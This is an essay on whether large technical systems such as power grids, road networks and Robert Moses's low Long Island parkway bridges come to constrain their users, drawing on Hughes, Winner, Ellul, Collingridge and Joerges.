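# Whether Large Technological Systems Come to Shape and Constrain the People Who Use Them

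## What it means for a technology to constrain its users

A large technical system is a big, coordinated network of equipment, organisations, rules and skilled people that performs a task, such as an electricity grid, a railway or a road network. Since the early nineteenth century, novelists, philosophers and engineers have worried that technology on this scale escapes its builders' control and comes to govern its users. Historians and sociologists of technology disagree about how justified this worry is. Some think that the available machines largely determine how a society lives, while others think that people decide what form machines take and could choose differently. Much of the disagreement depends on what "system" and "control" mean.

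### Large technical systems

Scholars have not agreed on a definition of a large technical system. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting (2018) instead list its attributes in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, and road transport has all of them.

Road transport is sociotechnical, meaning that its social and technical parts work only together. A car needs roads, traffic signals, refineries and fuel stations, but also insurers, mechanics, registration offices, traffic police and drivers who know the rules. Road transport is also large, because such systems cost billions or trillions of dollars, cover a great deal of land and change the lives of many people. It is coordinated, because its parts connect to move people and goods. And it is varied, because systems differ from one another, and from country to country, in form, management and style.

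A mature system also resists change, which the historian Thomas Hughes called momentum and other writers call lock-in. Mature systems can still decline, and Sovacool and colleagues count American electric streetcars and British coal among those that did. While a system lasts, they argue, it exerts a "soft determinism", meaning that it constrains what people do without dictating it. They also concede that theories of large systems may overstate successful planning from the top and understate conflict and failure.

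### Determinism and constructivism

Technological determinism covers views that technology develops largely by its own logic, or that it shapes society more than society shapes it. MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999), in their *Introductory essay* to a collection on the social shaping of technology, point out that these are separate claims. The first is a theory of technology, which holds that technical change follows science or its own course and reaches society from outside. The second is a theory of society, which holds that technical change causes social change.

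In its strongest form, the theory of society holds that technology is the basic condition of every social pattern and the most important single source of social change. Few thinkers have gone that far, but the anthropologist Leslie White did. He pictured a culture as three layers, with technology at the bottom, social arrangements in the middle and philosophy on top, and held that the bottom layer determines the others. Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill brings feudal society and the steam-mill brings industrial capitalism suggests a similar view. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, credits the remark with starting the modern debate.

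The best evidence for the theory of technology is simultaneous invention. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas argued in 1922 that once the boat and the steam engine existed, somebody was bound to build a steamboat. They noted that many inventions had more than one independent inventor, which suggests that no individual's choice mattered much. MacKenzie and Wajcman answer that the supposed duplicates often differ in important ways when examined closely.

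The stirrup is a good test case for the theory that technology shapes society. The historian Lynn White traced feudalism to it. Stirrups let a rider strike hard without falling off, which made the mounted charge devastating. Fighting this way required expensive horses, armour and years of training, and on White's account society reorganised itself to support a landed class of warriors who could afford it. That may have happened among the Franks, but the stirrup had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England. The Frankish outcome also depended on a decline in trade, which had left land as the only reliable wealth, and on rulers who were able to seize land and give it to knights. So the stirrup may have contributed to feudalism, but it did not produce it by itself.

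Social constructivism, by contrast, holds in its strongest form that social groups settle what a technology is for, what form it takes and what counts as its working. Its best-known proponents include the sociologists Wiebe Bijker and Trevor Pinch. Early in a device's life, different groups understand it differently and want different things from it. They argue and bargain until one version prevails and the argument stops, a point that constructivists call closure. On this view, saying that the winning design worked better doesn't explain why it won, because the groups were still deciding what "better" meant. According to Smith, historians who have studied the origins of technologies mostly agree that technologies are social products and open to democratic control. MacKenzie and Wajcman add that this matters politically, because people who believe that technology simply arrives will ask how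 to adapt to it, not how to shape it.

This case is strong on the origins of technologies but weaker on what happens afterwards. Constructivists tend to study the evolution of particular technologies, as Sovacool and colleagues observe, and pay less attention to how a whole system limits people over time. Someone who grows up in a suburb without buses gains little from learning that the planners could have chosen them. Many scholars now take the middle position that technology and society are "mutually constituted", as Wajcman (2002) puts it in *Addressing technological change*. That is surely right, but it leaves open how strong the influence is in each direction, which only the details of a given case can settle.

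### Ellul, Winner and the loss of control

The most sweeping argument that people have lost control is *The Technological Society* (1964), by Jacques Ellul, a professor at the University of Bordeaux. Ellul wrote it between 1952 and 1954, and according to Crabtree (2022), it was little known until the English translation came out. Its subject is "technique", Ellul's term for every method that people have rationally worked out for getting results efficiently. This includes propaganda, economic planning and management as well as machines.

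Ellul thought that technique drives its own development. When two methods compete, people can measure which is more efficient, and they adopt that one. Someone still appears to choose, but anyone who did the calculation would choose the same method, so in Ellul's view a machine could make the choice. Politicians are in a similar position once their experts have identified the one reasonable solution, so it hardly matters who is in charge.

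Ellul's claim that choice has disappeared depends on efficiency settling the matter. But efficiency is output for a given input, and somebody has to decide which outputs and inputs count. A factory that looks efficient when only wages are counted may look wasteful when injuries are counted too. A constructivist would say that people still make a choice when they define efficiency. *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* also records the charge by critics that determinist ideas in Ellul, and in his American reader Langdon Winner, do not fit the evidence.

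Winner, a political theorist, took Ellul as a starting point but called his formulations "often flawed". In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) set out to find what was reasonable in the idea that technology is out of control. The title refers to the loss of human freedom and, as Nordmann points out, has little to do with today's debates about autonomous vehicles. Winner did not think that machines have purposes. On his account, the problem is like a car whose driver is still at the wheel but no longer stands in the expected relation to it.

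Winner argues that people can lose control of a technology through a series of sensible decisions, even though the technology has no will. A device works only if its conditions are in place, so a society that chooses cars must also provide fuel, roads and repair shops. He calls this the technological imperative, and it is no more mysterious than the obligations that come with having a child. As the system grows, it depends on more things that its managers do not control, such as suppliers, customers and legislation. A failure in any of them can disrupt the system, so the managers try to control them too. But the system was supposed to serve customers' wants and legislators' goals. Once managers start to plan those as well, they are changing the ends to suit the means.

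Winner calls this reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means." In his account, large organisations bring it about by controlling their markets, influencing their regulators, looking for new missions when the old ones run out, stimulating the needs they serve, and discovering crises that only their own growth can solve. NASA had to find new reasons to exist after it put men on the Moon. Power companies advertised appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning of an energy crisis.

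Reverse adaptation also affects individuals. American college entrance tests relied on multiple-choice questions that a computer could score, and final-year pupils spent much of their time practising for them. An official of the testing organisation said teachers had warned that schools would stop valuing writing if the tests did not require it. The aims of education were shifting to fit what the equipment could score.

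Winner's most detailed case comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in Finland, after snowmobiles reached them in the 1960s. Herders adopted the machine because it let them round up their animals in a single operation, but it had consequences that nobody had chosen. They gave up the winter herding that had kept the reindeer used to people, and the animals went wild. Only an organised drive with snowmobiles could then bring them in. The herds shrank, possibly because the chases harmed pregnant females. Many families could not afford the machines and their upkeep, so they sold their animals and left herding. A highly egalitarian community quickly became unequal.

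Pelto did not draw a determinist conclusion. He found that differences between individual herders also affected who did well, and he rejected both purely technical and purely cultural explanations. Winner shows that reverse adaptation can happen and gives recognisable examples, but he does not show how common it is. He suggests measuring how much of the federal budget or of consumer spending follows the pattern, but says that doing so is not his purpose.

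### Four meanings of "control"

People who say that a system controls its users may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

People who say that a technology constrains its users may mean that it makes an option physically impossible. For example, a pupil cannot write an essay on an answer sheet that has room only for marking choices.

People who say a technology constrains its users may mean that it makes an option harder to choose. A commuter whose suburb has no bus can still walk ten miles to work, but this takes several hours a day. Much of what people call being trapped is this kind of difficulty, and its degree matters a great deal.

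Saying that a technology constrains its users may mean that it changes what they want or are able to do. Winner, following Marx, argues that a general need to travel turns into a specific need for a car once a society has organised itself around cars. Abilities change too, as when pupils who never practise writing lose the skill. This is the hardest kind of control to detect, because the people affected may not feel that anything is missing.

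Saying that a technology constrains its users may also mean that it gives some people power over others. When a power company holds nearly all the information about supply, it can announce a shortage that outsiders cannot check. Winner's later essay on the politics of artefacts extends this idea to how a design can favour some people or exclude others.

A single system can constrain its users in several of these ways at once. After the reindeer went wild, a Skolt family could hardly herd without a snowmobile, and herding with one was expensive. Households also began to want telephones and washing machines, and whether a family could get them depended largely on how well it had adapted to the snowmobile.

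### Three questions for every case

To judge whether people would have acted otherwise without the system, we need to compare them with a place that lacked it, a time before it arrived, or a group that went without it. Anglo-Saxon England provides a comparison for the stirrup. The Skolts' herding can be compared with their own herding a few years earlier, which is informative, but other things may also have changed in the meantime.

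A constraint may come from a technology or from the people who own and run it. Seymour Melman, a critic of military spending whom Winner quotes, insisted that men may be captives, "but only of other men", and thought that blaming the weapons made it harder to do anything about them. Marx likewise saw a master behind the machinery of the factory. Ellul would reply that any other master would have to run it in the same way. This is partly an empirical question. If the same equipment leaves its users free under another owner or other rules, the constraint came from the owner or the rules. The Skolts had no owner over them, and their difficulty came from the combination of the machine's speed and price, the animals' behaviour and their own decisions.

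How much a system constrains its users depends partly on whether they can refuse it, alter it or leave it, and this may change over time. A herder could easily have ignored the schoolteacher's snowmobile in its first winter, but a few years later refusing to use one could mean giving up herding. The constraint also depends on whether one person can leave alone or many would have to leave together.

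These questions are separate from how useful or popular a technology is. Winner says that every technology determines something, or it would be of no use. A bridge determines where people cross the river, and they are glad to have it. A system becomes a constraint when it removes an option that somebody wants or has good reason to want, or makes that option much harder to take. Suppose two people drive to work along the same road. One enjoys driving and could sell the car next week and take the train. The other would rather take the train but cannot, because no station is within reach. Only the second is constrained, although both behave the same way.

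Manufactured wants complicate this. If a system can shape what people like, it may have produced the driver's contentment. Winner says that such wants are real but not independent, and he admits that human needs have always reflected what was available. But if contentment is treated as a sign of constraint, the theory risks becoming impossible to disprove. A claim that a system has shaped its users' wants therefore needs other evidence, such as what people do when a real alternative appears or what those who remember life before the system think they have lost. Without such evidence, the simplest explanation is that people use the tool because they like it.

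## Electric power: how a system gains momentum

Thomas Hughes developed his idea of momentum mostly by studying electric power. He had trained as a mechanical engineer before he took a doctorate in European history, as The New Atlantis' *Remembering Thomas P. Hughes* recounts. In *Networks of Power* (1983), he compared how Berlin, Chicago and London electrified between 1880 and 1930. Engineers in the three cities had much the same science and machinery but built very different systems, which counts against the view that technology develops by its own logic. Hughes also found that a power system became hard to redirect once it was large, which limited people's ability to choose again. He wanted a theory that could account for both findings.

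### Three cities

In February 1884, the city of Berlin let Emil Rathenau's German Edison company lay cables within about 800 metres of a central square. In return, according to *Bewag AG*, a history of the utility, the company had to supply every customer who signed a three-year contract and pay the city a fee from its profits. Vattenfall's *Chronology Bewag (Berlin)* records that the first public station opened in 1885 and a second in 1886, and that the two shared a network by the end of 1887. The city and the company wrote new contracts in 1888, 1899 and 1906, so the terms remained negotiable while the network grew.

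Chicago had 20 competing electricity suppliers in 1892, when Samuel Insull took charge of one of them, the small Chicago Edison Company. He adopted two new technologies: transformers, which let him send alternating current over long distances at high voltage, and steam turbines, which produced cheaper power the larger they were. By 1907 he had merged the city's suppliers into one company with a virtual monopoly, as Hirsh and Sovacool describe in *Technological Systems and Momentum Change*.

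London's electricity supply was far behind in the early twentieth century. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, counts 65 electrical utilities there, with 70 generating stations, 49 types of supply system and 10 different frequencies. The average station had a capacity of little more than 5 megawatts, while a single turbine of the kind Insull bought in 1911 could produce 12 megawatts. A Londoner might use one kind of electricity to make toast at home, another for light at work and a third for the street lights on the walk back. Power was expensive, and people used little of it compared with Americans and Germans.

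Hughes attributes Britain's small electrical systems to Parliament rather than to poor engineering. Britain had excellent physicists, its universities taught courses comparable with those abroad, and its power stations were small but well designed. But from 1882 Parliament passed a series of laws that tied electricity supply to the boundaries of local governments. The engineers' professional body complained of "arbitrary boundaries, mostly of medieval ecclesiastical origin." These boundaries helped preserve local control, because a parish could not regulate or buy out a company whose power station stood in another district. People who valued local government therefore had a reason to keep electrical systems small, although this made their electricity expensive.

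This is the book's best evidence against determinism, because politics blocked a cheaper arrangement for decades even though the engineers knew about it and wanted it.

Hughes called his chapter on London "The Primacy of Politics", the one on Chicago "The Dominance of Technology", and the one on Berlin "The Coordination of Technology and Politics". Spinuzzi (2004) objects that separating technology from politics isn't very illuminating, and the Chicago case supports his objection. Insull's monopoly needed political support as well as turbines. As early as 1898 he was arguing for government regulation of power companies, because it would make their monopolies legitimate and their borrowing cheaper. Politics mattered as much in Chicago as it did in London, but in Chicago it favoured a large system.

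### From invention to style

Hughes divided the life of a system into phases, which Sovacool and colleagues list as invention, technology transfer, growth, momentum and style. The phases overlap and do not always come in that order.

Edison's invention, on this account, was a whole lighting system and not just a bulb. Transfer means moving a system to another place, which often requires redesign. Rathenau's company, for example, brought Edison's system to Berlin. Robert Fulton's steamboats ran well on the Hudson, but their deep, narrow hulls did not suit the shallow Mississippi. By 1818, Hughes notes, broad, shallow boats with a different type of engine had displaced them. During growth, managers extend the system's reach and output. A system gains momentum when past decisions begin to rule out other choices. Style means the features a system takes on because of local geography, law and values.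 Examples include London's scattered power stations and the small European cars of the 1950s, which made sense where governments taxed horsepower and petrol was expensive.

Hughes called the people who hold all of this together "system builders", distinguished by their work on machines, money and law at the same time. The inventor Elmer Sperry, whose biography Hughes wrote, found that established manufacturers seldom wanted his new products, so he repeatedly had to set up a company as well as invent a device.

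System builders devote much of their attention to the reverse salient, the lagging part that holds back the rest of the system. In the American Heritage interview *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, Hughes traced the term to a teacher's account of the battle of Verdun, where a German advance had pushed a dent into the French line and the French concentrated their efforts there. Edison, for example, could not develop the rest of his lighting system until he solved the problem of early light bulb filaments burning out quickly. Hughes preferred the military image to "bottleneck", which he thought too simple for a front where every part is moving.

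Progress in one part of a system can create a reverse salient in another. When shipbuilders adopted iron hulls and electric motors, the magnetic compass stopped working properly. Naval guns were gaining range in the same years, which magnified the compass's errors. Sperry and several others responded by inventing the gyrocompass, which magnetic fields do not affect.

Hughes called an invention conservative if it repairs an existing system and radical if it starts a new one. Edison's system used direct current, which was expensive to send over long distances. A rival system that used alternating current eventually solved this problem.

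The reverse salient can also explain simultaneous invention, which determinists have long counted as evidence for their view. Shields (2007), in *Theory and Practice in the Study of Technological Systems*, recounts how engineers struggled with power that leaked between high-voltage lines. Three of them solved the problem independently, at Westinghouse, General Electric and Cornell University. They were all watching the same system and could see the same obstacle, which can explain the coincidence without a general law of technical progress.

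### Load factor and the search for customers

Power companies wanted more customers, especially ones who used electricity when demand was otherwise low. Electricity is hard to store cheaply, so a company must own enough plant to meet the highest demand of the day, and it pays for that plant whether or not anyone is using it. Companies therefore wanted a high load factor, which is the average load (the power customers are drawing) divided by the peak load.

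Suppose a company sells electricity only for lighting. Demand peaks at 100 megawatts (MW) in the evening and averages 25 MW over the day, so the load factor is 25%. The company sells 25 × 24 = 600 megawatt-hours (MWh) a day. If the plant costs $60,000 a day to own, the company has to recover $100 of fixed cost on each MWh, on top of fuel.

The company then signs up tram lines and factories that draw 50 MW for 12 hours during the day, when few lamps are on, and so buy another 50 × 12 = 600 MWh. The average load doubles to 50 MW, but the peak is still 100 MW, so the company needs no new plant. Its load factor rises to 50%, and the fixed cost of each MWh halves to $50. If the same customers ran their machines through the evening instead, the peak would rise to 150 MW and the company would have to expand its plant by half.

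| Customers | Peak load | Average load | Load factor | Fixed cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting only | 100 MW | 25 MW | 25% | $100 |
| Lighting, plus 50 MW away from the peak | 100 MW | 50 MW | 50% | $50 |
| Lighting, plus 50 MW during the peak | 150 MW | 50 MW | 33% | $75 |

So the company gains from any off-peak customer who pays more than the cost of the extra fuel, and it can profitably offer factories and tram lines a low price. It also has a reason to expand well beyond its first district, because a wider area contains more people who use power at different hours. In *Momentum*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg sees this as a strictly technical reason for the growth of grids that span continents.

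Most Berliners relied on electricity for transport long before they had it at home. The city began replacing its horse trams with electric ones in 1895, and by the First World War electric trams were its main form of public transport. Yet only about 5% of Berlin's homes had electricity in 1914, according to the Deutsches Historisches Museum's *A Magic Glow* (2016). The share reached 25% in 1925 and 50% by the end of the 1920s.

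A company that cannot find enough customers with convenient habits may try to change the habits of those it has. Sovacool and colleagues observe that once people depend on a system, its operators can push them to use more of it or to use it in more profitable ways. This helps to explain the reverse adaptation that Winner saw in power companies, which advertised appliances while warning of an energy crisis because they had already paid for the plant.

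Customers benefited from the arrangement in many ways. Hirsh and Sovacool report that American households paid $5.44 per kilowatt-hour in 1892 and 10 cents in 1970, in 2004 dollars. Bigger and more efficient turbines account for much of the fall. Consumption grew by about 7% a year from 1920 to 1973, doubling every decade, but customers who bought more electricity as it got cheaper were not obviously being controlled.

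The harm fell mainly on people the companies did not want as customers. In the 1930s and 1940s, American companies wired dense districts and wealthy farms first and avoided poorer communities, although some farm families resisted electricity. British utilities in the 1990s discouraged their least profitable customers with high deposits and prepayment meters that cut off the supply when the credit ran out. By then these households could hardly manage without power, so losing it hurt them far more than never having it would have hurt earlier generations.

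### What momentum consists of

Hughes first wrote about momentum in 1969, to help explain why the German chemical company IG Farben cooperated with the Nazis. As Shields explains the argument, chemists and engineers at BASF, which later became part of Farben, mastered hydrogenation during the First World War. This process adds hydrogen to other materials to make new products. After the war they looked for another use for their skills and settled on making petrol from coal. Farben built a large plant to do this at Leuna in the later 1920s. Then the Depression ruined the market, and in December 1933 Farben signed a contract to supply Hitler's government. Hughes argued that the plant and the expertise had helped push the company towards the deal, though he did not deny that some executives may also have conspired with the regime.

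That explains why Farben badly needed a buyer, but it does not show that Farben had to accept this one, since a company can close a plant and take the loss. Some readers thought Hughes had described a technology with a will of its own. He later denied this, writing in 1987 that systems "do not become autonomous" but "acquire momentum."

By 1983 he was attributing momentum to whole systems. In his comparison with physics, a system's mass is its machines, structures and organisations, its velocity is its rate of growth, and its direction is its goals. Hirsh and Sovacool describe several sources of momentum in the American power industry.

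Sunk capital is the simplest source of momentum. The money a company has spent on a power station is gone whether or not the station runs, so the owner will keep it running as long as the electricity sells for more than the cost of fuel and upkeep. A newcomer has to recover the cost of building a station too. Owners also fight to get their money back. When California opened its electricity market to competition in the 1990s, the utilities won the right to charge customers for expensive stations that competition would make nearly worthless.

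Trained people add to a system's momentum because their skills are most valuable within it. MIT and Cornell created degree courses in electrical engineering, and the power companies hired managers who had taken them. An engineer who has spent twenty years running large steam stations has reasons, some of them sound, to recommend building another.

Other organisations came to depend on electric utilities continuing to expand. Bankers earned money by financing the expansion, and manufacturers such as Westinghouse and General Electric sold the utilities ever larger machines. The biggest turbines in use went from 208 MW in 1929 to 1,300 MW in 1972.

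For decades, regulation helped the electric power system gain momentum. State commissions protected utilities from competitors and made their income nearly certain. The utilities had in effect captured these commissions, which had small budgets, faced the companies' well-paid lawyers, and received some of the credit as the industry's prices kept falling.

From cases like this, Hughes concluded that society shapes a system most while the system is young, and that a mature system shapes society more. His example in a 1994 essay was the Electric Bond and Share Company (EBASCO), which controlled many American utilities in the 1920s. At first, outside forces shaped the company more than it shaped them. Later the balance reversed, and by then only something as large as the Great Depression could break its power. If Hughes is right, constructivists have described the early part of a system's life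 and determinists the later part.

The history of American electricity does not fit this compromise neatly. Insull was already campaigning for a kind of regulation that suited him in 1898, when his industry was young. Congress changed the industry profoundly in 1978, when it was mature. Hughes conceded that momentum "is not irresistible", and pointed out that public demands had forced carmakers to cut pollution and improve mileage. His claim holds as a tendency, but there was plenty of influence in the other direction at every stage.

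### Collingridge's dilemma

Even if systems are easiest to steer when they are young, there is a difficulty in doing so. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that early on, nobody knows enough about a technology's harms to justify controlling it. Genus and Stirling quote the rest of his argument in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow."

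His example was the motor car. In 1908 its makers could easily have changed the design, but nobody could have foreseen how badly millions of cars would pollute the air. Seventy years later the harm was plain, but roads, fuel supplies and much else had grown up around the car, so changing it would have meant changing many other technologies too.

Collingridge, who did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem, recommended decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply. In practice this means keeping several options open and preferring many small units to a few large, specialised ones.

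London's 70 small power stations look rather good by this standard, but Londoners paid high prices for their electricity. Nor did the stations' small size make the whole system easy to change, because a system of small parts is flexible only if the parts can work together. Engineers who wanted to join the networks had to deal with ten frequencies and dozens of voltages, as well as with Parliament.

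Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, raises a deeper objection, that complete ignorance gives no reason to prefer a flexible design to any other. Collingridge admitted that flexibility costs money, but if nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from petrol cars, nobody could work out how much it was worth paying for the ability to correct it. Croy answers that prediction comes in degrees, and that people could foresee much more about the electric car in 1990 than about the petrol car in 1908. He therefore recommends that some of the options under development, but not necessarily all, should be easy to correct.

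Croy seems right about this, which makes the dilemma a matter of timing. People can control a technology if they learn about its effects before too much depends on it. The danger is greatest when investment in a technology grows faster than knowledge of its effects.

### Systems that changed course

Within about fifteen years, American electricity lost several of the supports that had made it look unstoppable in the 1960s. Engineers could not make steam turbines much more efficient without making them unreliable, and units above 1,000 MW had distorted blades and furnace defects. The 1973 energy crisis made fuel expensive. Utilities had to ask for price increases, and customers who had been content for decades became hostile. Demand grew by only about 2.4% a year in the thirty years after 1973.

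Congress responded in 1978 with the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act, which included obscure incentives for small plants. Many of these plants made electricity and then used the leftover steam for industrial work, so they got more out of their fuel than a big station could. They proved able to compete, which undermined the case for treating power companies as natural monopolies. Hirsh and Sovacool report that companies other than utilities owned 1.5% of American generating capacity in 1992 and 34.7% in 2003.

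Households noticed a smaller change. Some could now choose a supplier, but their electricity still came over a grid, which even advocates of small-scale generation did not expect to replace. Users depended on the system as much as ever, although its managers had lost much of their control over it.

Other systems have changed course too, and Sovacool and colleagues add three later phases to Hughes's list to describe such changes. In one, reconfiguration, managers adapt the system and mostly stay in control. For instance, Britain's main shipping companies stayed in charge when shipping moved from sail to steam.

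Contestation means that control is in dispute. In 2011, the South African government launched a renewable energy programme that secured more than 5,000 MW of capacity from 77 independent projects. Eskom, the state-owned electricity monopoly, resisted by delaying the contracts to buy their power. An accident can have a similar effect. A broken rail caused a crash at Hatfield in England in October 2000. By the end of November, inspectors had found cracks at 3,400 sites on the British railways, and trains had to slow down at 850 of them. The industry's finances and institutions had to change as a result.

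Some systems have declined. In 1914 streetcars provided all the public transport in American cities. By 1937 only 4% of cities with public transport relied on streetcars alone, while half had only buses. French railways carried more than 70% of the country's overland freight in the 1920s and less than 40% by the 1970s, as motorways expanded. British coal declined over a longer period, first because of clean air laws and concern about smog, then because of oil and gas, and finally because of the privatisation of electricity. Production fell from 44 million tons in 1995 to 9 million in 2015.

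People who left one of these systems usually joined another, so leaving did not necessarily make them less dependent on large systems in general. Streetcar passengers took to buses and cars, French freight went by road, and British homes that gave up coal connected to the gas network.

### Whether momentum predicts anything

Hughes's idea of momentum has trouble explaining what happened to streetcars. By 1916 their owners had tracks, power supplies, trained crews and good lawyers, who had put most of the jitneys, the unlicensed taxis of the day, out of business. By Hughes's criteria, the streetcars had plenty of momentum, yet twenty years later they had lost most of their ground. If their decline is taken to show that their momentum was weaker than it looked, then "momentum" means only that a system lasted as long as it did.

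The historian R. A. Buchanan questioned in 1991 how much the concept of momentum explains. Shields tries to make the concept more exact with a "momentum profile", which records how much momentum a system has compared with similar systems and with its own past, which goals it serves, and which forces are speeding it up or slowing it down. His trial profile of American air travel rates its momentum as "large but relatively constant", which is a reasonable judgement rather than a measurement.

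Hughes's account has testable implications. If managers of mature systems prefer inventions that preserve those systems, the inventions that threaten them should come mostly from outside. American electricity fits this, since the challenge came from industrial firms and wind-power entrepreneurs. British shipping fits less well, because established companies managed the switch to steam. The account also implies that a single setback will seldom bring down a system, because its remaining supports will hold it up. Coal and the American utilities both suffered several setbacks before they gave way.

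These cases cannot show how reliable such predictions are, because all of the systems in them changed course. Many others did not, and Sovacool and colleagues note that established systems rarely declined completely during the past century. A fair test would measure each system's unrecovered investment, specialised workforce and legal privileges in advance, then compare how long high-scoring and low-scoring systems lasted. Until someone does that, momentum is mostly a description of persistence and a useful list of its possible causes.

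The comparison with physical momentum is also misleading in one respect, because a power system, unlike a moving body, keeps going only while people staff it, lend to it and lobby for it. When independent producers appeared in the United States, the utilities' bankers, equipment makers and engineering schools found that they could benefit from serving the newcomers, and the utilities lost their support. Predicting how long a system will last therefore requires knowing who sustains it and whether they have better opportunities elsewhere.

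## The parkway bridges of Long Island: control built into a design

A bridge needs much less support than a power system does. A low bridge blocks tall vehicles for as long as it stands, even if nobody remembers why it was built low. So perhaps a planner could use a bridge to enforce a social rule long after everyone who wanted the rule is gone. The standard example is the low road bridges of Long Island, near New York City. Winner (1980) claims in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* that the planner Robert Moses designed them to keep poor and Black people away from a public beach. Scholars have argued since the 1990s about whether the story is true and how much that matters.

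### Two arguments about technology and power

Winner used "politics" to mean arrangements of power and authority among people. Social scientists often advised against blaming machines for such arrangements because, they argued, only the social and economic setting matters. Winner agreed that the setting matters, but pointed out that this advice, taken literally, implies that what people build makes no difference.

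He gave two arguments that it does. The first is that the design of a device can settle a dispute within a community. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II, whose Chicago factory made reapers, was fighting the union of skilled iron moulders. He installed new moulding machines, at an estimated cost of $500,000, that unskilled workers could run. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and the factory gave them up after three years, but by then McCormick had used them to destroy the union. This case is difficult to reconcile with Ellul's view that people adopt whichever method is most efficient.

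A technology can shut people out even if nobody planned it. In the 1970s, disabled Americans pointed out that ordinary buses, pavements and plumbing kept many of them out of public life, mostly because designers had neglected them. Researchers at the University of California developed the mechanical tomato harvester from the late 1940s. It cut costs by $5 to $7 a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose. By the late 1970s the machine had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Two researchers who studied the episode concluded that the inventors had not intended to concentrate the industry.

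Winner's other argument is that some technologies require or strongly favour a particular form of authority, however people design them. In the 1986 reprint of *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner quotes Friedrich Engels's 1872 essay against anarchists who wanted to abolish authority. Engels said that even after a revolution, cotton mill workers would have to keep fixed hours and obey whoever ran the mill, because the steam engine set the pace. Marx took a different view in *Capital*, expecting industrial technology to make the rigid division of labour obsolete.

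People who argue like Engels may mean that a technology needs a certain form of authority, as a car needs wheels, or only that the two go well together. Advocates of solar power, for example, said only that it suited local democracy. The claim may also be about authority inside the system or in society at large. The atomic bomb needs a strict chain of command under any government, but a democracy can try to stop that discipline from spreading. Winner thought the evidence showed that hierarchy suits most large technical systems, but he left open whether they could run without it.

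Winner's main case was nuclear power. As uranium ran short, the industry might turn to plutonium, which reactors produce as a by-product. Terrorists or criminals could steal it, so governments would want background checks, wiretaps and informers, and these would affect ordinary citizens as well as the industry's workers. Russell Ayres, who studied the legal consequences in 1975, thought that after a theft the case for "literally turning the country upside down" to recover the plutonium would be overwhelming. Winner conceded that nothing is strictly required. But he argued that once the plants are running, people who object to such measures look like dreamers. This resembles the reverse adaptation he had described earlier.

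The boldest version of this argument now looks wrong. The environmentalist Denis Hayes suggested that safe reliance on nuclear power might be possible only in a totalitarian state, yet several democracies have relied on it for decades. Ayres's prediction is narrower, because it depends on plutonium becoming a common fuel. A reasonable test would be to compare police powers in countries that recycle plutonium with those in countries that don't. A society that builds reactors has to guard them, but how far the policing extends beyond the plants seems to be partly a political choice.

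### Caro's two witnesses

According to Winner, Moses built about 200 overpasses across Long Island's parkways, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, too low for the twelve-foot buses of the time. So white families with cars could drive to Jones Beach, Moses's celebrated public park, but poor and Black New Yorkers, who normally used public transport, had much less access. Moses also vetoed a railway extension to the beach.

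Winner took all this from *The Power Broker*, Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999), the sociologist Joerges traced Caro's account of the bridges to two interviews and found no earlier source. In one, Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, said Moses had told him to build the bridges too low for buses. In the other, Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, recalled noticing how low one bridge was, buying a yardstick and measuring the next one at eleven feet at the kerb. He said he knew at once what Moses had done. Koppelman told Caro this almost half a century after work on the parkways began in 1924.

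Koppelman observed the height of the bridges himself but only inferred the reason for it, so the evidence about Moses's motive comes from Shapiro alone. As one of Moses's closest associates, Shapiro was in a good position to know and had no obvious reason to invent a story that disgraced Moses. But he was describing a conversation from decades earlier, and nobody has produced a document that confirms it.

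Caro's claim was also more modest than many later versions. He never said that buses could not reach the beach. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* reproduces the passage, in which Caro says that buses had to take local roads, making the trip "discouragingly long and arduous." He adds that buses needed permits to enter state parks, and that Black groups who chartered buses found permits very hard to get. Joerges found that the story had changed as academics repeated it. One German article described the parkways as the only way to the beaches and credited Winner with discovering the low bridges.

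### Joerges's objections

Joerges's most important objection is that buses could not use the parkways anyway. American parkways were long, narrow parks for pleasure driving, and their operators had excluded commercial traffic since the days of horse-drawn carriages. Commercial traffic included buses as well as trucks. Joerges found only one apparent exception, the parkway from Washington to Mount Vernon, which admitted buses after a long and heated debate. If Joerges is right, Moses could hardly have let buses onto his roads even if he had wanted to.

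Caro later answered this in an interview excerpted in *Robert Moses Is A Racist Whatever*. He recalled Shapiro explaining that a law banned buses from the parkways and that a later government could change it, but "it's very hard to tear down a bridge once it's up." If that is right, the bridges were meant to keep buses out even if the law was repealed. But the ban also suggests an innocent explanation, because an engineer who expects no buses has no reason to pay for extra height. Both explanations would lead to low bridges, so the ban does not show which is correct.

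Joerges also points out that there were other ways to reach the Long Island beaches. A railway had served the island since 1877, ordinary roads ran alongside and across the parkways, and Moses himself later built an expressway next to them. These routes refute the versions of the story in which the parkways were the only way to the beaches, but they don't refute Caro's own claim, because a family with small children might well go somewhere else to avoid a slow bus ride.

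Civil engineers told Joerges that raising the bridges would have been very expensive, and unnecessary because the island had so many other roads. He thought that engineers' explanations needed checking too. He also suggested that the bridges were low because Moses took great care to fit each one to its surroundings, as part of a landscape he was designing for city people to enjoy from their cars.

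Joerges accepts that Moses shared the racial attitudes of his class but says that he never pursued explicitly racist schemes. Caro's account of the permits, if accurate, contradicts this. But in a 1951 report to the mayor, Moses complained that an 80-cent one-way fare was pushing low-income families to Coney Island, which was badly overcrowded. This is some evidence that he did not want to keep such families out, although he made the complaint to a politician, about 25 years after the parkway bridges were planned.

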